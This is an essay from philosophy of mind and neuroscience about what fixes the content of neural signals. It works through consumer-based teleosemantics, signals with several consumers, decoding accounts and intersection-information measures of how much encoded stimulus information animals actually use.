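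*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists including Cao, defines the user of a representation more broadly, as whatever the representation feeds into that performs the task in question. The user may be the whole animal, a subsystem, or even someone outside the animal. For a baby, its distress may represent only its own condition, but for the parents it represents a need for help. Because a researcher can describe an animal's tasks at several levels, the same state can have several users. This avoids the search for a single correct consumer, but it makes content depend partly on which task the researcher wants to explain.

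### Used, usable or merely recoverable

A state can also have a potential consumer that never uses it. Baker and colleagues separate four properties that researchers often conflate when they call a state a representation. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for some goal, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. The retina's output, for example, contains useful information about objects, but not in a usable format. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decoded format, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find the food.

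These differences affect how researchers work. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which notion of representation they had in mind and which one they relied on in publications. Some had actual use in mind but relied on usability in publications, while others had usability in mind but relied on information. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal, but its results are consistent with the fact that decoding a variable from recordings is much easier than showing that a circuit uses it.

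*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines representation in terms of recoverability. A state h represents a signal s if some readout procedure π recovers s from h, written π(h) = s. The procedure can be any method and need not be part of the brain or network. A state misrepresents if the recovered signal differs from the true one, provided that the procedure gets at least two different signals right. For example, if a person sees a rope and reports a snake, the report is the readout, and the person's brain activity misrepresents the rope as a snake.

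They illustrate the definition with artificial networks. In VGG19, which classifies images, they added random noise to the activity of an internal layer and searched for an image that would produce activity as close as possible to the noisy version. In the lower layers, the recovered images correlated at least 0.9 with the originals, even when the noisy activity correlated only 0.3 with the original activity. Many different internal states can therefore represent the same image under this definition. But VGG19 does not carry out this search itself, so the result shows how much information survives in the network but not how much of it the later layers use.

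The definition also gives a single state many contents. In the two-neuron example, 3n₁ − n₂ recovers X + 2Y, so the state (0, 1) represents "X + 2Y is −1" as well as "X is 1" and "Y is −1", and every other pair of weights gives another content. This makes content relative to a readout but not to a consumer. Onoo and colleagues present the framework as a way to put informational and teleological theories into practice, but it leaves out the functions that determine which readouts matter in teleological theories.

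A damaged circuit shows why functions matter. Suppose an injury halves the weight that the eye circuit gives n₂, so that at (0, 1) it computes ½ although X is still 1. If the current readout fixes content, the population now represents X as ½ and is wrong. On Millikan's theory, the pair still means "X is 1", because that content comes from the circuit's past successes, so the signal is correct and the circuit misuses it. Baker and colleagues give prism glasses as an example of misuse. A person who puts them on reaches to one side of an object, although the visual system still contains good information about where the object is. A theory that reads content directly off the present weights cannot distinguish misuse of a correct signal from an incorrect signal.

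Rathkopf, in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, makes a related argument about amounts of information, which neuroscientists measure in bits. Rathkopf imagines an animal with a sensory neuron that has three states, α for bright light, β for dusk and γ for dark. It is bright half the time, dusk a quarter of the time and dark a quarter of the time. The states match the light perfectly, so the neuron carries as many bits as there are in the light itself:

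½ × log₂ 2 + ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¼ × log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits

Now suppose that the motor neuron that receives the signal can't distinguish β from γ. It can distinguish only bright light from everything else, and because the light is bright half the time, it receives 1 bit. Rathkopf argues that 1 bit is the right figure for biology, because the extra half bit belongs to what he calls an idle correlation, a real correlation that the animal cannot exploit. A second motor neuron that responded only to γ would distinguish dark from everything else and receive about 0.81 bits. The same sensory neuron would then transmit different amounts of information about different things to its two receivers.

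The example shows that receivers can make a measurable difference, although bits are not contents, since an amount of information can't be true or false. Rathkopf argues that real measurements depend on receivers too. A neuron called H1 in the blowfly's visual system transmits an estimated 81 bits per second. To get such a figure, experimenters have to separate signal from noise, which requires knowing what the fly uses the neuron for. H1 is a favourite subject because its function is unusually clear. It tracks horizontal movement across the eye and connects directly to cells that help turn the fly left and right, whereas few cortical neurons have such an obvious use.

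Finding that neural activity affects behaviour doesn't settle its content either. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain controls its tongue strikes, but still disagree about whether the signals there mean "food" or "small moving object". A stroke there would also change the frog's behaviour, but not by means of any content.

Theories of actual use have their own problem with states that are not yet useful. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone. The phrase is of little use at first, but it may help when they later learn the language. High-dimensional activity in prefrontal cortex may be similar if it lets an animal pick up a new rule by adjusting a few readout weights. On Millikan's theory, a combination of variables that has never been useful to any circuit has no content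 for any consumer, even if a linear readout could start using it tomorrow. Someone studying how the animal learns the rule would still need to describe that combination, and usability is the better notion for that purpose.

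## One signal with several consumers

Consumer theories are simplest when a signal has only one consumer. When n₁ and n₂ supply both the eye circuit and the food circuit, those theories lead to an argument that the pair's activity has no single content:

1. A signal's content is the condition under which its consumer's response succeeds.
2. The same neural signal goes to several consumers.
3. Their responses succeed under different conditions.
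4. Therefore, the signal has no single content.

This conclusion leaves open whether the signal has several contents or none, because the phrase "its consumer" implies that there is only one. The signal has several contents if we apply the definition of content to each consumer in turn, and none if only a sole consumer can fix content. The argument is the same whether one neuron or a population carries the content. The examples below use the pair because neither circuit can do its job with n₁ alone.

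### Success as the source of content

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, bases an exact version of the definition on Millikan's theory. A signal represents whatever state of the world has to appear in the least detailed Normal explanation of how its consumer performed its function. Using the least detailed explanation keeps background conditions out of the content. For example, an explanation of how a heart circulates blood must include the oxygen supply, the closed circuit of vessels and the regular electrical impulses, but not the origin of the impulses or the constancy of gravity. The least detailed explanation of the eye circuit's past successes likewise includes X but not Y, although the moving things always had some colour.

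The argument as stated doesn't apply to Neander or Shea, since neither gives consumers a special role in fixing content. In the chapter *Correlational Information*, Shea explains that the primate visual system has so many cross-connections and feedback loops that it is very hard to find a single consumer for each representation. But Shea's theory still assigns contents by task, so a similar question arises about tasks.

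Consumer theorists already accept that a single signal can have two contents. A hen that finds food calls her chicks to it, and Millikan holds that the call means both "there is food here" and "come here and eat". The description comes from the condition that made the chicks' response succeed, and the instruction comes from the response the call has the function of producing. A description and an instruction don't compete, but the eye and food circuits give the pair two descriptions of the world, and one can be false while the other is true.

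### Connections, feedback and the number of consumers

The standard model of signalling has one sender and one receiver, but connections between neurons are many-to-many. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga treats this multiple connectivity as one of the main difficulties in applying teleosemantics to the brain. A neuron can receive between one and about 100,000 inputs, and many send signals to a large number of other neurons.

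The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that such a network divides clearly into senders and receivers. We can describe a neuron's firing as a signal, as receiving a signal or as sending another one, depending on how we divide the network. If every division were arbitrary, there would be no fact about how many consumers n₁ has.

Artiga replies that neuroscientists already use evidence to decide such questions. On one account of face perception, the occipital face area detects faces and sends its output to the fusiform face area, which identifies them. On a rival account, the fusiform area categorises the face first and the occipital area then analyses the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that something is a face, which is evidence against the first account.

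Evidence can also bear on how large a receiver is. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues trained people to identify invented objects called Greebles, and found that a region of the right fusiform gyrus no longer responded significantly more to faces than to Greebles. Defenders of a specialised face area answered that it lies next to another area that responds to bodies, so the region studied may have been too large. These disputes show that the choice of receiver need not be arbitrary. They don't show that every neuron's targets can be clearly divided, but the argument requires only two targets with different functions.

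Clear cases of one signal with several consumers are easier to find between animals than within one. A potential mate learns from a firefly's flash where the firefly is, while a predator learns where to find a small, nutritious insect. A chicken that sees a predator makes a call that warns other chickens and also shows the predator that the chicken has noticed it and could easily escape. Shea thinks it is rarer for a signal inside one animal to go to two entirely separate consumers.

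Shea's clearest example is corollary discharge, in which a command to the muscles also informs other parts of the nervous system about the coming movement. The worm *C. elegans* reflexively steadies its position when it feels pressure at the front. This reflex would interfere with forward movement, so the command to move forward also cancels it. For the motor system the signal means roughly "move forward", and for the steadying mechanism it means "the animal is moving forward", though Shea notes that the second content could instead be an instruction to stay inactive. The argument applies only if the same signal does both jobs. If the nervous system makes a separate copy of the command, there may be two vehicles with one content each.

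Feedback loops make it even harder to separate producers from consumers. When Jean-Michel Hupé and colleagues inactivated the motion area V5 in macaques by cooling it, responses in earlier visual areas fell, and in some cases those areas went silent. V5 receives signals that have passed through the earlier areas, but it also helps produce their activity.

Artiga suggests that models from evolutionary game theory can accommodate both complications. For feedback, he uses a game with four possible states of the world, S₁ to S₄. One player faces one of two problems and signals which one. The other player then makes the relevant observation and reports back. For the first problem, the useful distinction is between {S₁, S₂} and {S₃, S₄}, and for the second it is between {S₁, S₃} and {S₂, S₄}. Reliable signalling can evolve in this game. If the second player has only two messages, one of them could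 mean "S₁ or S₂" for the first problem and "S₁ or S₃" for the second, but the consumer is the same in both cases.

Artiga's worked model of multiple connectivity has two senders and one receiver. One sender detects only whether the state is in {S₁, S₂} or {S₃, S₄}, and the other only whether it is in {S₁, S₃} or {S₂, S₄}. The receiver needs both signals to choose the right one of four actions. Similarly, each brainstem cell that locates sounds combines signals from both ears. This arrangement resembles how n₁ and n₂ together supply the eye circuit, but it is the reverse of one signal with two consumers.

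The model can be reversed so that a single sender observes all four states and sends a different message for each. The eye receiver acts correctly if it separates {S₁, S₂} from {S₃, S₄}, and the food receiver if it separates {S₁, S₃} from {S₂, S₄}. The eye receiver's response to the message for S₁ succeeds in S₁ or S₂, and the food receiver's response succeeds in S₁ or S₃, so both succeed only in S₁. If the receivers gain something only when both are right, S₁ is a natural choice for the message's content. If each gains from its own correct action, there is more reason to assign the message a separate content for each receiver. Neither choice follows from the game itself, and Artiga explicitly leaves open what determines content.

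### Different uses and different conditions of success

In a brain, too, the answer depends partly on how circuits gain from success. Artiga uses Rosa Cao's list of three kinds of reward that neurons can receive. A connection can grow stronger when the cells on both sides are active together, a group of neurons can benefit from performing its task well, or the whole animal can reproduce. If only reproduction matters, the eye and food circuits share every gain and loss, which favours a joint condition of success. If learning adjusts each circuit according to its own results, their conditions are separate.

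Two circuits may also use a signal differently but depend on it for the same information. Shea describes a system in the parietal cortex that seems to record the number of items a person has just perceived, whether objects, tones or flashes. People could learn to report the number of objects by pressing a button and the number of tones by moving a slider. One could then say that the signal means "five objects" when it controls the button and "five tones" when it controls the slider.

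Shea prefers to say the signal means "five items" in both cases, while another signal indicates the kind of item. This explains how people can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw objects, and why a system trained on other numbers could handle seven items correctly the first time they appear.

The same reasoning would apply if both of the pair's targets used n₁ + n₂, one to steer the eyes and the other to steer a hand. The movements would differ, but both would depend on X, and the content "X is 1" would be enough for both targets. The eye and food circuits have no such common content, because X and Y vary independently and each circuit needs only one of them.

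### An error that misleads one consumer

Noise that causes an error only in the eye circuit can test the possible answers. Suppose X = 1 and Y = −1, and noise moves the pair from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5). The sum is now 2, which is wrong, but the difference is still −1, which is correct. Without noise, the pair would have these values if X were 2 and Y were −1.

The table gives the content of the noisy state on each possible answer to the argument:

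| Answer | Content of (0.5, 1.5) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | "X is 2 and Y is −1" | False |
| Disjunction | "X is 2 or Y is −1" | True |
| Only what the consumers share | Nothing specific about X or Y | Trivially true, if there is any content |
| Eye circuit privileged | "X is 2" | False |
| Food circuit privileged | "Y is −1" | True |
| Relative to each consumer | "X is 2" for the eye circuit, "Y is −1" for the food circuit | False for the eye circuit, true for the food circuit |
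| No content | None | Neither true nor false |

The conjunction gives the signal a single content and explains the eyes' mistake. But the signal is then false even when the food circuit uses it successfully. To explain that success, we have to add that the food circuit depends only on Y, which brings back a separate content for each consumer.

Adding an unrelated consumer can also change a conjunction. If an animal has only the eye circuit and noise moves the pair from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), the sum is still 1, so the signal is correct. If the animal later develops a food circuit, the difference matters too. The same noise then makes the signal false, because the difference is 0 instead of −1, even though nothing has changed for the eyes.

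This problem gets worse as the number of consumers grows. If 1,000 consumers each received the right value 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, all of them would receive the right value at once only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The conjunction would usually be false even though the signal was highly reliable for each consumer.

If the state's content is the disjunction, error is too rare. The noisy state is true even though it sends the eyes to the wrong place. It would be false only if both circuits went wrong, for example if noise added 0.5 to n₁ alone, changing the sum to 1.5 and the difference to −0.5. The truth of the disjunction also isn't enough for either circuit to succeed, since Y being −1 doesn't help direct the eyes. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, raises a similar difficulty for theories on which a signal carries a disjunction of everything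 that correlates with it. An alarm call with such a content can be true when there is no predator, but biologists assign alarm calls more specific contents.

Restricting the content to what the consumers share works for the number system, where there is a common variable, but the pair has no such variable. The strongest claim that logically follows from each of "X is 2" and "Y is −1" is the disjunction "X is 2 or Y is −1". A less artificial claim, such as "there is an object", explains neither the eye movement nor the choice of food.

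We need a reason to let one consumer rather than another fix a signal's content. Millikan's theory provides one for the firefly, because it requires the producer and the consumer to cooperate. The flash evolved to attract mates, so the mate's response fixes its content and the predator's doesn't. Stegmann points out a problem with this requirement. Some predatory fireflies imitate the flashes of females of other species and eat the males that approach. Biologists describe these flashes as deceptive, but on Millikan's theory they have no content, because predator and prey don't cooperate. The requirement also gives no reason to favor the eye circuit or the food circuit, since both cooperate with n₁ and n₂.

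Relative content explains both why the eyes miss and why the animal chooses its food well. Adding a food circuit doesn't change what the signal means for the eyes. *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* defends this view for communication between animals. On this view, consumers alone determine content and cooperation isn't required, so one trait can mean different things to different consumers.

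A drawback of this view is that we can't say whether (0.5, 1.5) is correct until we name a consumer. A neuroscientist who writes that a population represents motion would have to say which circuit it represents motion for. The noise arose in n₁ and n₂ before either circuit received the signal, yet on this view the pair misrepresents something only relative to a circuit. We can still say that the pair's rates were wrong for the values of X and Y. Relative content also needs a principled way to count consumers, and some critics deny that such content is a natural property.

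The last answer avoids talk of content and describes only the rates, the weights and the behaviour. On this account, the sum was 2 when X was 1, so the eyes moved to the wrong place. An engineer may need nothing more to repair the circuit. The description also groups states that have the same effect, such as (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), because they have the same sum. But to explain why a sum of 2 is a failure when X is 1, we have to mention that the circuit's job depends on the sum matching X. A consumer theorist would say that this relation gives the signal its content.

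Relative content seems the best of these answers for circuits that learn separately and need different variables. The case for a conjunction is stronger if the circuits succeed or fail only together, as in the game with a joint reward.

### Which decoder counts

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and theoretical neuroscientist, faces a similar choice, though his account doesn't start from the consumer's success. *Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) defines neural representation by encoding, which turns a quantity in the world into firing, and decoding, which recovers the quantity from the firing. The decoder is the one that minimizes the difference between the original and recovered quantities over all the inputs. Other decoders can extract functions of that quantity for later processing. One population therefore has several decodings, and anyone who fixes content by decoding must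 specify which one determines it.

Eliasmith holds that a population represents the variable on which all the other decoded variables depend. Suppose the brain decodes both an object's position, x, and its square, x², from the same neurons. Position determines its square but not the reverse, since −3 and 3 both square to 9. By this criterion, the population represents position.

Sometimes each variable determines the other, as with x and 2x. In such cases, Eliasmith picks the variable whose units belong to a coherent and useful theory. Position is a standard quantity in science, so a theory of the brain should use it too.

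Under Eliasmith's rule, the content cannot be X or Y alone, because neither determines the other. It is the pair (X, Y), which determines both. The average of X and Y together with half their difference would determine them equally well, but motion and colour are more useful categories. The rule therefore leads to a single joint content, much like the conjunction.

Eliasmith's account avoids some of the conjunction's harsh implications because it treats accuracy as a matter of degree. Someone who has just seen a black dog can say that it was black, and perhaps a dark black. If we show them increasingly similar colour samples, they will eventually pick the wrong one. Eliasmith thinks it would be hasty to conclude that they misrepresented the dog. No neural signal is perfectly precise, so representations are better or worse rather than right or wrong.

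On this view, the noisy state (0.5, 1.5) gives the joint value (2, −1), when the true value is (1, −1). It is off by 1 for X and exact for Y. This describes both circuits well as long as we keep the two errors separate, because a single total would hide which circuit is affected. For example, the state (0.5, 0.5) gives (1, 0), which is also off by 1 in total, but the error affects the food circuit and not the eyes.

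The rule still depends on which decodings count. If every possible set of weights counted, the brain's actual circuits would make no difference to content. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) argues that a neural state's meaning depends partly on how the brain uses it. If a state occurs whenever something blue is in view, but the brain never uses it to pick out blue things, the state does not mean "blue" to that brain. Content depends on the operations that precede or follow a state, and the most common ones help determine its core meaning.

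If the pair drove the eyes far more often than it guided the choice of food, its core meaning would presumably be closer to motion. Frequency of use is one way to privilege a consumer, but it is a doubtful guide to importance. A circuit might use the pair only once a year, to escape from a predator, and the animal's life might depend on it. Similarly, in Papineau's vervet example, rare encounters with eagles can fix what the monkeys' call means.

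Eliasmith also says that a vehicle represents a content about something "with respect to a system", and takes the system to be the complete nervous system. The pair therefore has content relative to only one system. If the eye circuit or the food circuit could be the system instead, the same formula would allow the pair to have a different content for each circuit.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

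The multiple-consumer problem resembles the older problem of whether the frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing", but the older problem arises even if the signal has just one consumer.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses the dragonfly to distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy about what a signal represents, which it calls horizontal and vertical. Certain neurons in the dragonfly fire only when a small target moves in the right direction through their part of the visual field. Their firing steers the dragonfly onto a path that catches the prey about 95% of the time. For simplicity, we can assume that the prey is always a mosquito. In horizontal indeterminacy, the candidates for what the signal represents are different stages in the causal path to it, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye. In vertical indeterminacy, they are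 different properties of the same thing, such as being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious.

The consumer helps determine whether the signal represents a mosquito or a pattern of light. The motor system's success depended on there being a mosquito to catch, so the pattern of light isn't part of the content. The consumer doesn't help much in deciding whether the signal represents the target's size or its food value, because both contributed to that success.

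Whenever the dragonfly succeeded, the candidates "mosquito" and "food" went together, so its successes cannot distinguish them. X and Y do not go together in this way. The eye circuit could succeed whatever the value of Y, and the food circuit whatever the value of X, so their successes pick out different conditions.

This difference affects which solutions can work. Artiga proposes that, among the properties that explain the consumer's success, the content is the one that best explains why the others occur together. For example, cystic fibrosis helps explain both lung inflammation and infertility, while neither explains the disease. Similarly, being a mosquito helps explain why the dragonfly's target is small and nutritious. The proposal gives no reason to choose between X and Y, because their values don't tend to occur together.

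Artiga denies that the dragonfly represents all the candidate contents at once, because no scientist would assign it a content such as "black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous mosquito". A joint content of motion and colour is much less odd, since neuroscientists often describe a population of neurons as encoding two variables.

Making content relative to a consumer does not solve the older problem that several contents can fit the same consumer. Let Y = −1 stand for green, and suppose that green fruit in the animal's past was always unripe and low in sugar. Specifying the food circuit as the consumer rules out motion as the content, but the signal could still mean "green", "unripe" or "low in sugar".

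## Information that is present and information that behaviour uses

In the two-neuron example, we chose the weights of the eye circuit and the food circuit. Experimenters who record from a real brain rarely know the weights of a neuron's targets. They have to work out from recordings and behaviour which information the targets use, since successful decoding alone can't show this.

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (2017), Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues propose reserving the term "neural code" for features of neural activity whose information about a stimulus the animal uses to behave appropriately. Researchers had often applied the term to whichever features carried the most information about the stimulus. A feature can be a neuron's firing rate, the timing of its spikes (the brief electrical pulses it sends) or a weighted sum of activity across a population.

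In their example, an animal sees a green or a blue light and earns a reward by moving left for green and right for blue. On single trials, a feature carries stimulus information if it predicts the colour better than chance, and choice information if it predicts the movement better than chance. If a feature carries only stimulus information, the animal isn't using it for this task. A feature that carries only choice information, such as activity behind a habit of going left, can't help the animal match its movement to the colour.

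### Both kinds of information, but no help with the task

A feature can also carry both kinds of information and still contribute nothing to performance. Let r₁ and r₂ be how long two neurons take to fire their first spikes after the light appears. Suppose both times are about 10 milliseconds for green and about 20 for blue, with some random variation. An experimenter can then tell the colours apart by checking whether r₁ + r₂ is below or above 30 milliseconds.

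The circuit that makes the decision may have no signal that marks when the light appeared. In that case it can use only the order of the spikes, which is given by the sign of r₁ − r₂. For example, suppose the two spike times sum to 20 milliseconds on each of two green trials. The animal correctly moves left when the spikes come at 9 and 11 milliseconds, but wrongly moves right when they come at 11 and 9.

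Panzeri and colleagues plot each trial as a dot, with r₁ on one axis and r₂ on the other. The line r₁ + r₂ = 30 separates green trials from blue ones, and the line r₁ − r₂ = 0 separates moves to the left from moves to the right. Because the lines cross at a right angle, knowing which side of the first line a dot is on doesn't help to predict its side of the second. The first neuron's spike time carries stimulus information, because it is earlier for green, and choice information, because for either colour a later spike makes a move to the right more likely. Yet the animal chooses correctly on only half the trials.

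If an experimenter rewarded an animal for reporting motion but the animal's response depended on n₁ − n₂, the neurons n₁ and n₂ would behave in the same way. The animal would be guessing about the motion, even though n₁ would carry information about both the motion and the response.

If the two lines in the plot coincide, the decision uses all the stimulus information in the two features. If they cross at a smaller angle, the decision uses only some of that information, for example because it depends on r₁ alone.

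Averages over many trials can hide a mismatch between the information that neurons carry and the information that the animal uses. Suppose that spike times and the number of spikes both differ between two colours, and that the animal's correct choices depend on the number. As the experimenter makes the colours harder to distinguish, decoding from spike times and the animal's performance both get worse. The two curves may match closely even though the colour information in the spike times plays no part in the choices. To test whether it does, the experimenter has to check whether the animal makes more mistakes on the trials where the spike times indicate the wrong colour.

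A simple way to test whether an animal uses decoded information is to count the trials on which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also chooses correctly. If their successes were unrelated, a decoder that is right on 80% of trials and an animal that is right on 75% would both be right on 60% (0.8 × 0.75). A higher figure suggests that the animal uses the decoded information, or something correlated with it.

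### Measuring the overlap in bits

This count depends on which decoder is used, and the decoder may work quite differently from the animal's brain. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) replaces the count with intersection information, a measure that needs no decoder. Intersection information is the part of the stimulus information in neural activity that also informs the animal's choice.

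Let S be the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. The mutual information I(S:R) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus:

I(S:R) = H(S) − H(S|R), where H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The stimulus information I(S:R) is H(S) − H(S|R), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the stimulus in bits and H(S|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the response is known. The choice information I(R:C) has the same form, with the choice C in place of S. Even together, the two quantities don't determine how much of the information is common to all three variables.

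For that, Pica and colleagues use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. If the sources are the stimulus and the response, and the target is the choice, the parts are:

- shared (or redundant) information, SI(C:{S;R}), which either source provides on its own;
- information unique to the stimulus, which the recorded neurons do not carry;
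- information unique to the response, such as the effects of attention or a habitual preference;
- complementary (or synergistic) information, which only the two sources together provide.

The shared part looks like the right measure, but it can be positive even if the neuron carries no information about the stimulus. Suppose that a mouse licks a spout only if it hears a tone and is thirsty. Tone and thirst are independent, each is present on half the trials, and the recorded neuron fires whenever the mouse is thirsty:

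| Tone (S) | Neuron (R) | Lick (C) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Silent | No | ¼ |
| No | Fires | No | ¼ |
| Yes | Silent | No | ¼ |
| Yes | Fires | Yes | ¼ |

The mouse licks on a quarter of trials, so the uncertainty about licking is about 0.81 bits. It never licks without a tone and licks on half the trials with one, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on tone trials. Half of all trials have a tone, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the tone provides 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about licking. The same calculation gives 0.31 bits for the neuron.

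To find how much of this is shared, Pica and colleagues use a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. The shared information is the largest value of I(S:R) − I(S:R|C) across all joint probability distributions of stimulus, response and choice that keep the real relations between stimulus and choice and between response and choice. The relation between stimulus and response may change. I(S:R|C) is the mutual information between stimulus and response once the choice is known.

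In the example, one permitted set makes the neuron fire exactly when there is a tone. Half the trials have neither a tone nor firing, a quarter have both with a lick, and a quarter have both without a lick. I(S:R) is 1 bit and I(S:R|C) is about 0.69 bits, a difference of 0.31. No permitted set can give a larger difference, because shared information can't exceed what each source provides alone. The tone and the thirst neuron therefore share 0.31 bits about licking, although the neuron's actual firing is unrelated to the tone.

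Pica and colleagues solve this by also calculating the information that the response and the choice share about the stimulus. They take the smaller of the two quantities:

intersection information = min{SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C})}

The thirst neuron provides no information about the tone, so it can't share any with the choice. The second quantity is zero, and the intersection information is min{0.31, 0} = 0.

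The same formula gives the expected results for n₁. Let X and Y each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Then n₁ is 1 on a quarter of trials, −1 on another quarter and 0 on the rest. It determines X except when it is 0, so it carries ½ bit about X. If the animal's response follows n₁ + n₂, the response always matches X. Both shared quantities and the intersection information are then ½ bit. If the response follows n₁ − n₂, it matches Y. In that case n₁ still carries ½ bit about X and ½ bit about the response, but its intersection information for X is zero.

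Intersection information cannot exceed the stimulus information, the choice information or the information that stimulus and choice carry about each other, so it is zero whenever one of these is. It can also be zero when all three are positive. Suppose a neuron's rate depends on an object's colour and on the animal's thirst, while the choice depends on the object's position and on thirst. The neuron carries information about the object and about the choice, and the choice carries information about the object, but the object's colour doesn't affect the choice.

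### How much information animals use

Pica and colleagues first applied the measure to 299 cells in the primary somatosensory cortex of rats, which receives signals from the whiskers. The rats touched a surface with their whiskers and turned to one of two drinking spouts depending on the surface's texture. The researchers compared the number of spikes over tens of milliseconds with their timing at the scale of milliseconds. To score timing, they weighted each spike by when it occurred, choosing weights that made the score almost uncorrelated with the spike count.

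They also compared two areas in mice that heard a sound on the left or right and turned towards it in a virtual-reality maze. They used recordings from 329 neurons in the auditory cortex and 384 in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links the senses to movement. The results, in thousandths of a bit, were:

| Activity | Stimulus information | Choice information | Intersection information | Share of stimulus information used |
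|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat, spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 | About 80% |
| Rat, spike rate | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | About 30% |
| Mouse, auditory cortex | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 24% |
| Mouse, parietal cortex | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 73% |

In the rats, spike timing carried more than twice as much intersection information as firing rate, an advantage that measuring stimulus information alone would have missed. Timing also carried a good deal of choice information outside the intersection, which could reflect influences such as attention or a preference for one spout.

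The contrast between the mouse areas is less certain. Stimulus information in the parietal cortex was half that in the auditory cortex. This difference was not statistically reliable, but it accounts for much of the gap between 24% and 73%. Those percentages have standard errors of 11 and 24 points.

Both analyses depended on the animals' mistakes. The rats chose correctly on about 77% of trials. If an animal never made a mistake, its choice would always match the stimulus, and it would appear to use all the stimulus information in every neuron, even in a neuron with no influence on the choice.

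This also matters in studies of learning, because animals make fewer mistakes as they learn. Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, followed eight mice as they learned to lick when a pole touched their whiskers in one position and not in another. At first, the neurons carried some information about the pole's position but almost none about licking. As the mice learned, the stimulus information grew, and the share of it used in their choices rose to more than 75%. Intersection information still increased when the researchers selected trials to keep performance at 75% throughout. However, the share of stimulus information used in choices was calculated only from neurons with clearly detectable intersection information, which were just over half of the total by the end.

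The early sessions are the most interesting for a theory on which learned use fixes content, because a decoder could recover the pole's position before the mice had learned what to do with it.

In people, the use of information can change within seconds. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) showed 30 volunteers a series of 12 discs and asked them to estimate the average position of the source behind them. Halfway through, the volunteers judged whether the source was on the left or the right. The next two discs affected the final estimate less if they contradicted this judgement. Magnetic recordings from the parietal cortex carried no less information about the contradictory discs, but less of it was intersection information. Volunteers with a larger drop in intersection information tended to show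 a larger bias. Park and colleagues suggest that, for contradictory discs, the direction in activity space that carried the discs' position was less aligned with the one that informed the estimate, like the crossed lines in the plot of spike times.

Single neurons can give a misleading idea of what a population contributes. In *MINT*, which introduces software for such analyses, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) examined neurons in the auditory cortex of mice as the animals distinguished high from low tones. About 90% of the stimulus information in single neurons was intersection information, far more than the 24% in the earlier experiment, but the task was different and the researchers had selected neurons that carried task-relevant information. As they combined more neurons, the part of the stimulus information that behaviour did not use grew. Based on stimulus information, it seemed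 that about 23 neurons could explain how well the mice performed, but based on intersection information, it would take about 34. Both figures are extrapolations, because each group contained only 20 neurons.

Khosravi, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity*, point out that such calculations usually treat each neuron in isolation. They developed a method to test whether a neuron's past activity improves predictions of behaviour after accounting for the rest of the recorded network. In 100 auditory neurons from mice doing a tone task, it found some that responded to the tone and predicted the behaviour but did not meet the test for intersection. The activity of these neurons differed between correct and incorrect trials mainly before the tone began, whereas the difference in intersection neurons lasted long after it.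 The activity of the first group may therefore reflect the animal's state or bias more than its use of the tone. Each analysis included a network of only ten neurons, so unrecorded cells could account for some of these effects.

### From correlation to intervention

None of these methods shows that the recorded activity causes the choice. If a decision depends on r₁ alone but r₂ rises and falls with r₁, r₂ will have intersection information even if no target uses it. Recording both features can reveal that r₂ only tracks r₁, but experimenters can't record everything. They can instead set r₂ themselves. If the choice then stops following r₂, something other than r₂'s effect on the choice produced the earlier correlation.

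The classic intervention of this kind was in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex whose neurons respond to motion. Each neuron fires most for one direction, and its firing on a single trial partly predicts which direction the monkey will report. In 1990 Salzman and colleagues stimulated MT neurons through a microelectrode while monkeys judged the direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards the direction that the stimulated neurons fire most for.

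This experiment is informative because stimulation shifted the monkey's reports in a predictable direction. Panzeri and colleagues distinguish areas that supply information about the stimulus from areas that only allow an animal to do the task, for example by keeping it attentive. Disturbing either kind of area could make performance worse. But if MT affected only attention, stimulating neurons that prefer upward motion should not make the monkey report upward motion more often.

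Interventions can also contradict what recordings suggest. O'Connor and colleagues recorded from the somatosensory cortex of mice that used their whiskers to judge where a pole was. Both the rate and the timing of spikes carried information about the pole and the choice. The researchers then reproduced the informative firing rates by shining light on neurons they had made light-sensitive, and the mice responded as if they had touched a pole that wasn't there. Changing spike timing relative to whisker movement made no further difference. The mice therefore seem not to have used timing in this task, although the rats' results suggest that texture judgements depend on it.

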